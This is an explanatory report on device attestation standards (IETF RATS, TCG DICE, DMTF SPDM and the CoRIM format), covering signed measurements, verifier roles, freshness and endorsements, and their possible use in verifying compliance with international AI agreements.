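# IETF RATS, TCG DICE and DMTF SPDM: device attestation standards and their use in international verification

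## What device attestation is and who writes its standards

Device attestation is a procedure in which a computing device gives a remote party signed evidence of what hardware it is and what software it runs. Network operators use it to keep tampered machines off their networks, and cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it confidential data. Some proposals for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence would use it for the harder task of letting one state check machines in another state's data centers.

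Suppose an inspector receives a file from an accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models, in a foreign data center. According to the file, the chip runs version 5 of its maker's firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware (a personal computer's BIOS is an example). The data center's operator could have edited the file, and the operator's government may have had a motive to do so. The inspector therefore needs a reason to believe the file.

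If the file is plain text, there is no good reason to trust it. Attestation blocks the ways of faking it one at a time.

### From a plain statement to a signed measurement

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. The common function SHA-256, for example, turns the word "hello" into a 256-bit number that begins with 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, while the number for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one byte in many megabytes of firmware likewise produces an unrelated hash. The inspector therefore only needs to compare two short numbers to check whether a chip runs the firmware that its maker released, and the maker can keep the firmware itself secret.

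A measurement is a hash, or some other recorded value, that describes what a device has loaded or how it is configured. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, describes the usual way of taking one in its guide, *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024). As a machine starts up, each stage of its software hashes the next stage, stores the result where later stages cannot change it, and then starts that stage. A bootloader, for example, hashes the operating system before handing over control. The order matters because malicious software that ran before it was measured could record the hash of the legitimate version instead of its own. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), an industry specification, also allows measurements to be raw data, such as a version number or a configuration setting.

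A digital signature protects the measurement after it leaves the device. The device holds a private key, which is a secret number, while anyone may know the matching public key. The device uses the private key to compute a signature over the hash. The inspector can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash. The check fails if the operator changes one digit of the file.

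A valid signature doesn't show whose key made it, since the operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign anything with it. Certificates address this by having one party sign a statement about another party's public key. The Trusted Computing Group compares a device certificate to the serial number plate on a product. It usually contains the model name, the serial number and the device's public key, and is signed by the manufacturer. Manufacturers tend to issue certificates in steps, forming a certificate chain. For example, the manufacturer uses its root key to sign a certificate for a product line, then uses the product line's key to sign a certificate for each chip. The chip signs the measurement with its own key. An inspector who already has the manufacturer's root public key and accepts it as a starting point (a trust anchor) can check every link without relying on the operator's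 word.

A genuine file can still be out of date, because the operator could save it in spring, when the chip runs the permitted firmware, and send it again in autumn. To prevent this, the inspector's side first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict and that almost never repeats. The device signs the nonce and the measurement together, so a file saved in spring cannot contain the nonce sent in autumn.

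If each stage of a device's software measures the next, nothing measures the first. The part that people must therefore trust without evidence is called the root of trust. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a BIOS in read-only memory. It measures the bootloader, but typically only the manufacturer vouches for the BIOS itself. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the root of trust in many current processors isn't tiny, because it includes loading microcode and getting the memory controller working, which the processor must do before it can measure anything.

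The word "chain" has two meanings in this field, which are often confused. In the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), a "chain of trust" is the sequence of measuring stages that begins at the root of trust, whereas "trust chain" usually refers to certificates.

### How much a signed hash is worth

An operator can fake an unsigned statement simply by editing text, but faking a signed measurement requires getting the private key out of the chip, tampering with the code that does the measuring, or persuading the manufacturer to certify a false key. Signing therefore makes faking harder, though how much harder depends on who the operator is. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. They list opening the chip, disturbing its power supply and clock, and picking up secrets from its power consumption among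 the attacks that highly protected hardware might have to withstand. A government that hosts the data center has possession of the devices, and it may well have the laboratories and time for such attacks. Anyone who compromises the factory step in which devices receive their keys can also forge evidence later.

Even authentic evidence covers only what the device measured. A verifier cannot tell from a firmware hash which model the chip trained last month or how many other chips are in the next hall. The hash also does not cover the rest of the same server, where the disk controllers, the management controller and the accelerators may each have their own root of trust.

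Another limit is that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, not that the measurement is. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have produced the values long before signing them, for instance at start-up, and stored them since. If an attacker took over the running firmware in the meantime, a hash from start-up would still look correct.

A hash that matches the maker's published value identifies the firmware but does not show that it is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group exists to promote attestation, yet its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) admits that an opaque hash gives a customer no meaningful assurance when a state compels a cloud company to install compromised software. The hash becomes meaningful when it is linked to evidence about the software, such as an audit, or a public copy that anyone can examine together with a log that prevents the operator from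 quietly swapping it. The log does not guarantee that anyone has examined the copy. An inspector in a foreign data center faces an operator that its state could compel in this way, so two states that wanted to rely on attestation would have to agree on the firmware as well as the file format.

### Three bodies and their shares of the work

The inspector also needs software that can read the file, and chips from different makers may produce quite different files. Several attestation mechanisms exist for particular families of products, but there is no interoperable way to create and process evidence across manufacturers, according to the working group charter in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*. Three industry bodies have written the standards most relevant to this problem.

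The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body that writes protocols for the internet. Its working group on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) names the parties' roles in attestation and the messages they exchange, and writes data formats for those messages. In RATS vocabulary, the accelerator is an attester, the signed file is evidence, and the software that checks the file for the inspector is a verifier.

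The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) began in 1999, under another name, to develop the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores a computer's keys and measurements and signs the measurements on request. The TPM is the forerunner of the later standards, but it is usually a separate chip, which is often impractical for small or cheap devices. TCG wrote the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for these devices because it needs very little extra hardware. DICE gives a device keys that depend on both a secret in its hardware and the code measured at start-up, so changing the code changes the keys.

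DMTF, formerly the Distributed Management Task Force, is an association of companies that writes standards for managing computer systems. Its Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component of a machine, such as a server's main processor, request and receive certificates and signed measurements from another, such as an accelerator. The specification allows both the hash and signature algorithms that the United States has standardized and the Chinese national ones, SM3 for hashes and SM2 for signatures. This ought to interest rival states, although the two sides of an exchange still need at least one set of algorithms in common.

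The three can work together in a single device. A key from DICE signs the measurements, SPDM carries them to the host machine, and a RATS format carries them to a remote verifier. Manufacturers are not required to combine them this way, and each allows many combinations of options.

Companies write most of the standards, and they include both American and Chinese firms. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) lists contributors to its 2024 overview from Intel, NVIDIA, Google and Huawei, among others, and one from the United States government. This is cooperation between engineers and does not commit any state to anything.

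### How settled the documents are

Some documents that an agreement might cite are finished standards, and others are drafts that could change next month. Their titles often don't indicate which are drafts.

The IETF publishes its finished documents as RFCs (the letters once stood for "Request for Comments"), which come in several grades. An Informational RFC describes or explains. The RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, published in January 2023, is an Informational RFC. It went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community, but according to a notice at its head, it is not a standards-track specification. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format for attestation claims, became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the standards track, in April 2025.

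An Internet-Draft ranks below both. According to the guide *How the IETF works*, it has no formal status, its text may change at any time, and it expires if it goes unchanged for more than six months. Some drafts are still important. CoRIM, the format in which manufacturers are to supply the values that a verifier compares with the evidence, was still a draft in November 2026, after more than ten revisions. The IETF's list of RATS documents from the end of that month includes eight RFCs, six of them Proposed Standards and two Informational. It also includes 35 related drafts that individuals submitted and the working group had not adopted, several of them about AI models. A draft with "rats" in its file name may therefore represent only one author's view.

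TCG distinguishes published specifications, such as its *Attestation Framework* of November 2025, from public review drafts, which it circulates for comment and may still change. DMTF also distinguishes drafts from standards. It labelled the December 2024 version of SPDM 1.4 a "Work in Progress" and warned on the cover that the document was not a standard and might change profoundly. DMTF published version 1.4.0 as a standard in May 2025.

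The remaining grade is the International Standard of ISO and IEC, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Unlike the other grades, it is decided by national bodies, which are the members of these two organizations. Under the normal procedure that ISO (2026) describes, a draft International Standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote. The TPM 2.0 specification is an International Standard, and SPDM became one on February 3, 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF announced in March that the international text contains version 1.3.1, which is older than the industry's own version, 1.4.0. An agreement that named only "SPDM" would not make clear which of the two versions the parties meant.

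Even an International Standard is voluntary, and the SPDM specification leaves decisions about security policy to its users. The RATS group's charter likewise excludes formats for appraisal policies, the rules by which a verifier judges evidence. This works for companies, because each customer decides for itself which devices to trust. Rival states would have to decide together, or at least accept each other's decisions. They would need to know how far these standards already provide a common format for evidence that both sides could read and neither could easily fake, and what the states would still have to agree on themselves.

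## How IETF RATS divides the work of attestation

To use a signed file from an accelerator, an inspector needs to know which keys are genuine, which firmware hashes are acceptable and what to do when a check fails. The chip's manufacturer usually knows the keys and hashes, while the inspector's authorities decide how to respond to a failed check. The RATS architecture, which the IETF published as RFC 9334, assigns each of these responsibilities to a named role. Birkholz and colleagues meant it as a common vocabulary for existing and future attestation systems, so it does not prescribe a type of processor or a protocol.

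### The seven roles

The attester produces evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the verdict, which is called an attestation result. When a laptop joins a company network, for instance, the laptop is the attester and the switch that lets it on is the relying party.

The other four roles supply what the verifier and the relying party need for their judgments. An endorser vouches for the device in signed statements called endorsements, for example that a certain signing key exists only inside the chip. A reference value provider supplies reference values, such as the hashes of released firmware, for the verifier to compare with the evidence. The verifier owner and the relying party owner, typically administrators, write the rules for the judgments, called appraisal policies.

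| Role | Typical holder | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Device | Nothing | Evidence |
| Verifier | Software or online service | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for evidence | Attestation results |
| Relying party | Network switch, data owner's server | Attestation results, appraisal policy for attestation results | Nothing (it makes a decision) |
| Endorser | Manufacturer | Nothing | Endorsements |
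| Reference value provider | Manufacturer | Nothing | Reference values |
| Verifier owner | Administrator | Nothing | Appraisal policy for evidence |
| Relying party owner | Administrator | Nothing | Appraisal policy for attestation results |

Suppose the accelerator's evidence contains two claims (a claim is a piece of asserted information, often a name and a value). One is the firmware's hash and the other is that the debugging port is off. The verifier uses the manufacturer's endorsement to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It looks for the hash among the reference values and applies its owner's policy, which might require the port to be off. It then signs a result, which can be a yes or no or a longer set of claims. The relying party applies its own policy to this result and might accept only results from the last hour. It treats the device as noncompliant until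 a valid result satisfies that policy.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. The verifier assesses trustworthiness, and the relying party then decides whether to trust the device. Two relying parties can therefore read the same result and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

One organization can hold several roles, and several organizations can share one. A manufacturer often acts as both endorser and reference value provider, and a bank could run its verifier and its relying party on one machine. The RFC also allows a device's operator to run the verifier that checks it. That is fine for a company checking its own laptops, but a rival state would have little reason to believe the result.

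### Inside the attester

An attester has at least one target environment and at least one attesting environment. The target environment is the part somebody wants to know about, such as the firmware. The attesting environment reads the target's registers and memory, hashes its code and signs the resulting claims.

The attesting environment is kept separate from the target because a target with access to the signing key could forge evidence about itself. The strength of this separation varies widely between devices. A dedicated security chip can provide it, or just an ordinary process under the operating system, and in a Bluetooth speaker the only real barrier may be a sturdy case. The attesting environment also isn't always a single piece of hardware. A TPM stores and signs measurements but doesn't collect them, so the attesting environment is the TPM together with whatever component supplies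 the measurements.

In a layered attester, a part can be a target at first and become an attesting environment later. The RFC's example is a device with a BIOS in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel:

1. The BIOS measures the bootloader. It signs the claims or stores them where the bootloader cannot alter them.
2. The bootloader starts and becomes an attesting environment itself. It measures the kernel and signs those claims before starting it.
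3. The finished evidence contains one set of claims about the bootloader, signed by the BIOS, and another about the kernel, signed by the bootloader.

The kernel could also measure an application, which would add a third set of claims. The BIOS is the root of trust here, so an endorser has to vouch for it.

A verifier has to judge such evidence from the bottom up. A malicious bootloader could sign the hash of the permitted kernel and then start a different kernel, so the verifier can trust the claims about the kernel only if the bootloader's own hash is acceptable.

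A composite device, by contrast, has several attesters side by side. The RFC describes a large network router with many slots, each of which measures its own startup and produces its own evidence. Only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. As the lead attester, it collects the other slots' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router and sends everything to the verifier. Several routers can form a larger composite device in the same way, with one as the lead.

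A server with a main processor and eight accelerators has a similar structure. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC is vague about whether each part signs its own evidence, and about whether the lead attester relays that evidence or appraises it and passes on only a verdict. If it passes on only a verdict, the remote verifier depends on another verifier inside the machine under inspection.

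Signing by each part matters in modern servers because the lead attester cannot read a component's memory directly over connections such as PCIe, which commonly links processors to accelerators. The component's firmware answers the request, and malicious firmware can return whatever the lead attester expects. Evidence about the layout matters too. Richardson and colleagues compare a composite device to a car whose tires are separate components, and note that a car with three wheels is not trustworthy, however good each tire is. An inspector counting a server's accelerators would need layout evidence as well as a valid signature from each chip. The taxonomy was an individual draft that the working group never adopted, and in August 2026 Richardson and colleagues moved the work to the group's wiki.

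*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a working-group draft, considers servers whose processor and accelerators come from different suppliers. One verifier may not be able to judge such a machine. Each supplier may run a verifier for its own parts, and some may not want to reveal their reference values to anyone else. In one arrangement, a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to the right component verifier and combines the results. The lead and component verifiers have to trust each other fully, and a compromised lead verifier could approve a malicious device on its own.

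### Who sees the evidence

The RFC describes two ways to get from evidence to a decision. They differ in who carries the messages, and therefore in who can see the evidence.

In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, which checks it against a policy and returns a signed result. The device stores the result without interpreting it and later presents it to one or more relying parties, each of which applies its own policy. A relying party needs only the result, just as an immigration officer needs only a citizen's passport and doesn't ask for the birth certificate the citizen showed a government agency to get it. The process fails if the verifier rejects the evidence, if the result doesn't satisfy the relying party or if the verifier is unreachable.

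In the background-check model, the relying party acts like an employer who asks a former employer about an applicant. The device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without interpreting it. The verifier compares the evidence with its policy and returns the result to the relying party, which then applies its own policy. This route may reveal the evidence to the relying party unless it is encrypted for the verifier.

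The passport model lets the device's operator choose which results to show. The operator might benefit from showing an old favorable result, but gains nothing by hiding an unfavorable one, because the relying party treats a device without a result as noncompliant. In the background-check model, the verifier sends the result straight to the relying party, so the operator can't choose. A deployment can also combine the models. A relying party that has run a background check can give the result to the device, which then uses it as a passport with other relying parties.

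Birkholz and colleagues write that in the passport model a common format matters more for attestation results than for evidence. The evidence passes only between the device and its verifier, so they can use any format they both support. The result goes to relying parties that may deal with devices from many manufacturers. A verifier can translate vendor-specific evidence into a vendor-neutral result, which simplifies the relying party's policy. The relying party also needs to check only the verifier's signature, instead of keeping keys for every manufacturer.

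Two rival states that accepted the same verifier could manage without a common evidence format, as long as the verifier's results came in a common format. If each state insisted on running its own verifier, both verifiers would have to read the evidence from every type of device the agreement covered.

Reading many types of evidence is already a burden in commercial use. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are isolated areas that a processor protects from the rest of the machine. Each TEE platform has its own evidence format, and cloud companies wrap the evidence in further layers. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel and AMD evidence as four platforms, because each vendor's evidence differs between a bare machine and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each added format requires more code that reads data from possible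 attackers, and one bug in that code can compromise the whole verifier.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built an alternative in which the evidence identifies a small program that can check it. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can do, and reports the program's hash along with the result. The verifier therefore needs no platform-specific code. Someone still has to decide whether the program checks the evidence correctly, and a state carrying out an inspection would be unlikely to leave that decision to the state being inspected.

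### What each role has to trust

When software "trusts" another party, somebody has usually added that party's key to the software's protected list of trust anchors. A relying party's list holds the verifier's key, or the key of an authority that certifies the verifier. Anyone who can add a key to this list can make the relying party accept false results without touching the device.

A stored key shows who signed a result, but an intruder may have taken over the verifier since the key was stored. For more assurance, the relying party can require the verifier to attest first. The verifier then acts as an attester and sends evidence about its own hardware and software, while the relying party temporarily acts as the verifier. If the evidence passes, the relying party accepts the verifier's results about other devices. The relying party must still trust whoever endorsed the verifier's hardware.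 *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) says that in existing systems for attesting software across organizations, trust in the verifier, or in the endorsements behind a hardware root, is bilateral and configured in advance.

The relying party also has to trust its owner, who supplies its policy. An attacker who can change the verifier's policy, endorsements or reference values can turn a rejection into an approval, so two parties that wanted to check a verdict would have to inspect these inputs as well as the verifier's code.

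Attestation can also put the attester at risk, because evidence may reveal that a device runs firmware with a known weakness, which would help an attacker choose a target. Before sending anything sensitive, the device can require the verifier to identify itself, or even to attest. If both sides require this first, neither can begin, so at least one must have some evidence it considers safe to show a party it doesn't trust.

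The verifier usually trusts devices indirectly. Its owner stores the manufacturer's key, and the verifier accepts evidence from any device the manufacturer endorses. This scales well but is often too broad. A company may want to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make.

The owner can instead store the keys of individual devices, after checking each with the manufacturer or analyzing its security. Birkholz and colleagues give physical possession as a reason to do this, since a device on the owner's premises is safer from tampering than the same model in someone else's hands. Instead of maintaining a long list of keys, an owner of many devices can run its own endorser, which vouches only for those devices.

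An inspecting body (the state or international organization that checks compliance with an agreement) could use this method by recording the key of every chip it had counted. The host could then no longer pass off evidence from an unregistered chip as evidence from a registered one. However, the host would still hold the registered chips, so the inspecting body would lack the physical protection that makes such a list attractive to a company.

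### Three ways to show that evidence is fresh

An operator could save valid evidence on Monday, replace the firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence to the verifier on Friday. The RFC describes three defenses against such replay: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers.

With synchronized clocks, the attester signs the current time along with its claims. The verifier subtracts this time from its own and compares the difference with a limit in its policy. If the limit is ten minutes, Monday's evidence fails on Friday because it is four days old. The attester's clock has to be trustworthy, though, and many TEEs only have access to a clock outside their protected area. An operator who controls that clock could set it to Friday on Monday, have the chip sign the evidence, and send it on Friday.

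Nonces work even if the attester has no clock. Evidence from Monday fails on Friday because it doesn't contain Friday's nonce. Nonces require an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier needs some memory to keep track of each nonce it has sent. The relying party can also generate the nonce, according to *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that sets out both models message by message.

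Since a nonce dates only the signature, the RFC suggests that the attester also report how old the measured value was when it signed. The verifier can then check that

(time since the nonce was sent) + (age of the value at signing) < limit.

If the verifier sent the nonce five seconds ago and the chip measured its firmware at startup 30 days before that, the measurement is 30 days and five seconds old. It exceeds a one-day limit even though the signature is new. This method works only if the verifier can trust the attester to report the measurement's age correctly.

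The verifier must also check that the nonce in the evidence matches the one it sent, or the nonce gives no protection. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that part of a widely known open-source verifier skipped this check and accepted replayed evidence. When several verifiers share the work, Deshpande and colleagues assign the check to the lead verifier, which must pass the nonce to the others.

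Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor periodically sends to all participants. The attester includes the latest one in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it is still current. The identifier in Monday's evidence has expired by Friday, so replaying it on Friday fails. Replay still works within a single epoch. If epochs last an hour and one begins at noon, evidence from 12:05 still passes at 12:55, even if the operator changed the firmware at 12:10. In return, the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each of thousands of devices, and only the distributor needs a clock.

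Messages take time to arrive, so a verifier should also accept a few recent identifiers, which lengthens the period in which replay is possible. An attacker on the network can lengthen it further by delaying new identifiers on their way to the verifier. The verifier then stays in Monday's epoch and accepts Monday's evidence as fresh. Signing the identifiers prevents forgery, and good transport can reveal missing or reordered ones, but according to the RFC, neither stops a simple delay.

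The RFC does not define a format for epoch identifiers. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, draft, July 2026) proposes several, including timestamps, counters and random values, and calls the distributor the "Epoch Bell". Parties that don't trust each other would have to agree on who operates it.

Attestation results can become stale as well. In the passport model, a device could receive a favorable result on Monday and show it on Friday after its firmware has changed. The verifier can put an expiry time in the result, and the relying party can set a stricter limit. A time limit can't remove the problem completely, because a device's state can change a moment after it signs its evidence.

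### What the RFC leaves to others

RFC 9334 defines what the messages mean but doesn't specify a wire format, the rules for which bytes represent a firmware hash or a verdict. Other specifications define the formats, and a verifier may receive evidence in one and issue results in another. The RFC deliberately leaves the format open because a single fixed one would have excluded many existing systems. As a result, two products can both follow the RFC and be unable to exchange a single message. Following the RFC also doesn't show that a product is secure. Birkholz and colleagues note that one must examine a specific protocol to know whether it handles the threats they list.

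The RFC also leaves open how the verifier checks the attester's signatures. The verifier might hold a manufacturer's root key, a database of the devices' public keys or a guarded list of secret keys that it shares with the devices. Birkholz and colleagues call this choice critical to security, but the architecture does not standardize it. The later draft on interaction models requires that the verifier can obtain the keys but likewise does not specify how to distribute them.

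*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) describes the usual solution, a certificate chain. The verifier's owner installs the root certificate, and the endorser supplies the certificate for each attesting environment's key. The verifier may already have that certificate, fetch it when needed or receive it with the evidence. By mid-October 2026, the IETF's steering group had approved the document but not yet announced the approval. The document will update RFC 9334 and take precedence where the two differ on endorsements or reference values.

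Thaler and colleagues leave the signature algorithm and the delivery of certificates to individual protocols. They also don't specify whether an unreachable endorser delays a check or makes it permanently impossible. If a company can't reach an endorser, the cause is probably an outage at a supplier. In an international agreement, the endorser might be a manufacturer in the inspected state, whose government could order it to stop answering, so the inspecting body would want to collect the certificates beforehand.

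## How endorsements differ from reference values

Suppose an accelerator sends a verifier signed evidence that its firmware has hash H. To judge the evidence, the verifier also needs an endorsement of the signing key and a reference value for the hash.

| Statement | Kind | Usual source | Result if it is missing | Result if someone forges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chip's firmware has hash H" | Evidence | The chip | The verifier knows nothing about the chip's firmware | Other firmware passes as H |
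| "This key exists only inside genuine hardware of model M" | Endorsement | Manufacturer | The key could belong to a laptop | A laptop passes as an accelerator |
| "H is an acceptable hash for model M" | Reference value | Manufacturer | The verifier can't tell what H means | A genuine chip passes with malicious firmware |

A forged endorsement does the most damage, because the forger can then sign any evidence. A forged reference value is harder to notice. An operator could install altered firmware with hash X and get X onto the verifier's list. The chip is genuine, its signature is valid and X is the hash of its firmware, so no check of the evidence can reveal the fraud. An attacker could also delete the approved firmware's hash from the list, which would make every compliant chip fail verification.

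The same manufacturer usually issues both endorsements and reference values, sometimes in one file, so people easily confuse them.

### Actual state and reference state

The RATS Endorsements document by Thaler and colleagues is largely an attempt to clear up this confusion. It was still not an RFC in late November 2026.

Thaler and colleagues distinguish actual state from reference state. Actual state describes one device at one time, so each claim has a single value. Reference state describes what such a device might be like, desirable or not, so each claim can have a set of values. For example, an accelerator runs one version of its firmware, while its maker may have released four good versions and know of two bad ones.

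Reference values describe reference state, which is the state a device's actual state is compared against. Evidence and endorsements both describe actual state, even if the manufacturer wrote the endorsement years before the device is checked. Evidence comes from the device itself, while an endorsement comes from somebody outside it, such as the manufacturer or a certification body.

The verifier compares the actual state with the reference state under its appraisal policy. The policy might require a value to be on an allowed list, not to be on a forbidden list, or to fall within a range. A manufacturer can suggest how to make the comparison, but the verifier's owner decides. An inspecting body could therefore reject firmware that the manufacturer considers good, for instance because it lacks a feature that an agreement requires.

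### One word with two meanings

The Trusted Computing Group uses "endorsement" more broadly. The glossary in its *DICE Attestation Architecture*, a public review draft from July 2026, counts reference values as endorsements, along with device identity certificates and "endorsed values", which are facts about a device that the verifier doesn't match against evidence. The glossary lists an endorser role but no reference value provider. But the draft also defines a wrapper for attestation messages that gives the two separate type codes, 0 for reference values and 1 for endorsements.

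This could cause trouble in a legal text. An agreement might require each state's verifier to accept "the manufacturer's endorsements". In the RATS sense, the verifier would have to accept the manufacturer's statements about which chips are genuine. In the Trusted Computing Group's sense, it would also have to accept the manufacturer's list of firmware hashes, which might let the manufacturer decide what firmware complies with the agreement. A manufacturer required to "supply endorsements" could also hand over its certificates, withhold its firmware hashes and claim to have met its obligation.

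The confusion could also cause software errors. A verifier adds the claims in an endorsement to those it has accepted about the device, but uses a reference value only for comparison. If it treated the reference value H as an endorsement, it would record H as the chip's actual hash, regardless of the hash the chip reported.

### Endorsements that depend on a condition

Some endorsements apply only to devices in a certain state. A laboratory might certify an accelerator only if its serial number is in a given range and its firmware has particular settings. The verifier adds the laboratory's claim to its record of the device's actual state only if the device meets both conditions.

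One endorsement can also satisfy the condition of another. Suppose the verifier holds these two:

- From the laboratory: if memory encryption is on and the serial number is between 1000 and 9999, the device has certificate C.
- From the manufacturer: if the firmware hash is H, memory encryption is on.

The evidence contains hash H and serial number 5000. On its first pass through the list, the verifier skips the laboratory's endorsement, because nothing yet shows that encryption is on. It then adds the manufacturer's claim that encryption is on. On the second pass, the laboratory's conditions hold, so the verifier adds certificate C. The third pass adds nothing, so the verifier stops.

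Thaler and colleagues prescribe repeated passes through the list of conditional endorsements until a pass adds none. Without this repetition, the result would depend on the order of the list. A list of n conditional endorsements needs at most n + 1 passes, because every pass except the last adds at least one of them.

The endorser sets the condition under which an endorsement applies, and the verifier's owner can't change it. If a laboratory tested only firmware H, an owner who loosened the condition to cover other firmware would be attributing to the laboratory a claim it didn't make. The owner can still disregard the certificate.

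Conditional endorsements make the verifier more complicated because it may need extra code to read the endorsers' matching rules. Thaler and colleagues accept that a verifier embedded in a very small device might not support conditional endorsements at all.

### Who may endorse which component

A server may combine hardware, firmware, an operating system and applications from four vendors, each of which endorses its own part. The appraisal policy has to specify who may endorse each part, for example by listing acceptable trust anchors for each class of component. A single list of trusted endorsers isn't enough, because the operating system's vendor may know nothing about the hardware.

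The verifier can't rely on the evidence to decide which endorsers to trust, because the maker of a counterfeit device could program it to name an accomplice as its endorser. The evidence may contain an identifier that helps the verifier find possible endorsements, but the verifier's policy must still authorize the endorser. Two states with the same evidence and endorsements could therefore disagree about whether the hardware is genuine if only one of them accepts the manufacturer as an endorser.

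### When an old endorsement hides a newer one

A manufacturer can change its assessment of firmware that has not changed. Suppose it signs an endorsement in January that a device with firmware hash H is trusted. In June somebody finds a flaw in that firmware, and the manufacturer signs another endorsement that a device with hash H is untrusted. Both signatures are valid, and the manufacturer itself is still trusted. Anyone who delivers endorsements to the verifier could deliver January's and withhold June's.

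A nonce doesn't prevent a verifier from relying on an outdated endorsement, because it shows only that the evidence is recent. An expiry date helps only in part, because an endorsement issued in January that expires in December still looks valid in July, even if it is outdated by then.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the verifier get its endorsements from a source it trusts to supply the current set, such as the manufacturer, over an authenticated connection. Alternatively, it can check for changes separately, through a revocation list or a sequence number that covers all of an endorser's statements. For example, if the sequence number shows that the manufacturer has issued 41 statements and the verifier has received only 40, the verifier can detect that one is missing.

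An inspecting body might collect endorsements in advance in case the manufacturer stops answering. But the stored copies can go out of date, and it can only check whether they are current by asking the manufacturer again.

A verifier also needs to know when the endorser's signing key has to be valid. Suppose a chip signs evidence in March, the manufacturer's signing key expires in May and the verifier checks the evidence in July. The endorsement might count if the key had to be valid in March, but not if it had to be valid in July. Thaler and colleagues leave the choice of date to each protocol or policy.

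### CoRIM, a file format for both

The RATS Endorsements document explains what endorsements and reference values mean, but it doesn't define a file format for them. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines one, called CoRIM, and a procedure for using it. Employees of NVIDIA, Arm and Huawei helped write the document.

A CoRIM file contains an identifier and one or more "tags", written in CBOR, a compact binary format similar in structure to JSON. A CoMID tag describes hardware and firmware, a CoSWID tag identifies software, and a CoTL tag lists the other tags that are currently in force. The file can name a profile, which specifies the form the optional parts must take for a particular type of device. A verifier that doesn't recognize the profile must reject the whole file, so two states' verifiers would need to support the same profiles as well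 as CoRIM itself.

The creator normally signs the file, and other parties can add their signatures to the same contents. A verifier's policy can require several signatures. Two states could therefore require both their signatures on any list of permitted firmware, whoever compiled it.

### What a CoRIM file can express

A CoMID tag consists of statements about components. A statement can apply to every component of a certain model, to a group or to one individual item. Every CoRIM verifier must support three types of statement:

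- A reference value statement lists the measurements that a component should have.
- An endorsed value statement adds a fact that does not appear in the evidence, such as a test result.
- A conditional endorsement adds such a fact only if certain components are in a certain state.

Verifiers should also support six other types, but they don't have to. One type identifies the keys that sign a device's evidence, and another can link known vulnerabilities to successive firmware versions. A third, the domain membership statement, lists the components that make up a larger device.

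An inspector could use a membership statement to describe a server with eight accelerators. Support for these statements is optional, so an agreement would need a profile that makes it compulsory. The verifier checks that every component on the list appears in the evidence, but it doesn't look for extra ones. A server with a ninth accelerator would therefore still match, although the inspector may well be more worried about an extra accelerator than a missing one.

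A reference value can be an exact hash or a looser criterion, such as a minimum security version number. Manufacturers typically raise this number when they fix a security flaw. If the minimum is 7, the verifier accepts version 8 as soon as the manufacturer releases it. This is convenient for a company, but an inspecting body would be accepting firmware it had never examined. Exact hashes avoid this problem, but someone has to update the list of accepted hashes after every release.

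Each reference value statement covers only one component, so it can't specify which versions of different components are safe together. Suppose a server is safe with firmware A1 and controller firmware B1, or with A2 and B2, but not with A1 and B2. Separate lists for the two components would permit all four combinations. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that reference value statements alone can't in general describe a complex device, so the file's author has to add conditional endorsements or rely on conventions in a profile.

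### Two validity periods and a list of current tags

A CoRIM file can have one validity period for its contents and another for its signature. For example, a manufacturer might sign with a validity period that ends in 2030 but limit the list of hashes inside the file to March 2027. The contents period helps the verifier decide which of two conflicting statements applies. The signature period concerns the signer's standing, and the verifier checks it during appraisal.

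Both periods are optional in the draft. A verifier must discard an expired file, but a file without an expiry date could circulate until somebody revokes it.

A CoTL tag offers some protection against withheld updates if the verifier's policy requires one. The verifier then ignores every tag that is not on a current list, and it rejects the whole list if any tag on it is unavailable. A relay therefore can't deliver the newest list while withholding one of the new tags. It could still deliver an older list with the older tags, but only until that list's mandatory expiry date. If the manufacturer issued lists valid for one week, the relay could do this for at most a week.

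### One appraisal from start to finish

Birkholz and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four phases:

1. The verifier checks the signatures and dates on its inputs, discards whatever fails and converts the rest into a common internal form. It accepts no new input until the appraisal is over.
2. It enters the claims from the evidence in a record of the device's actual state.
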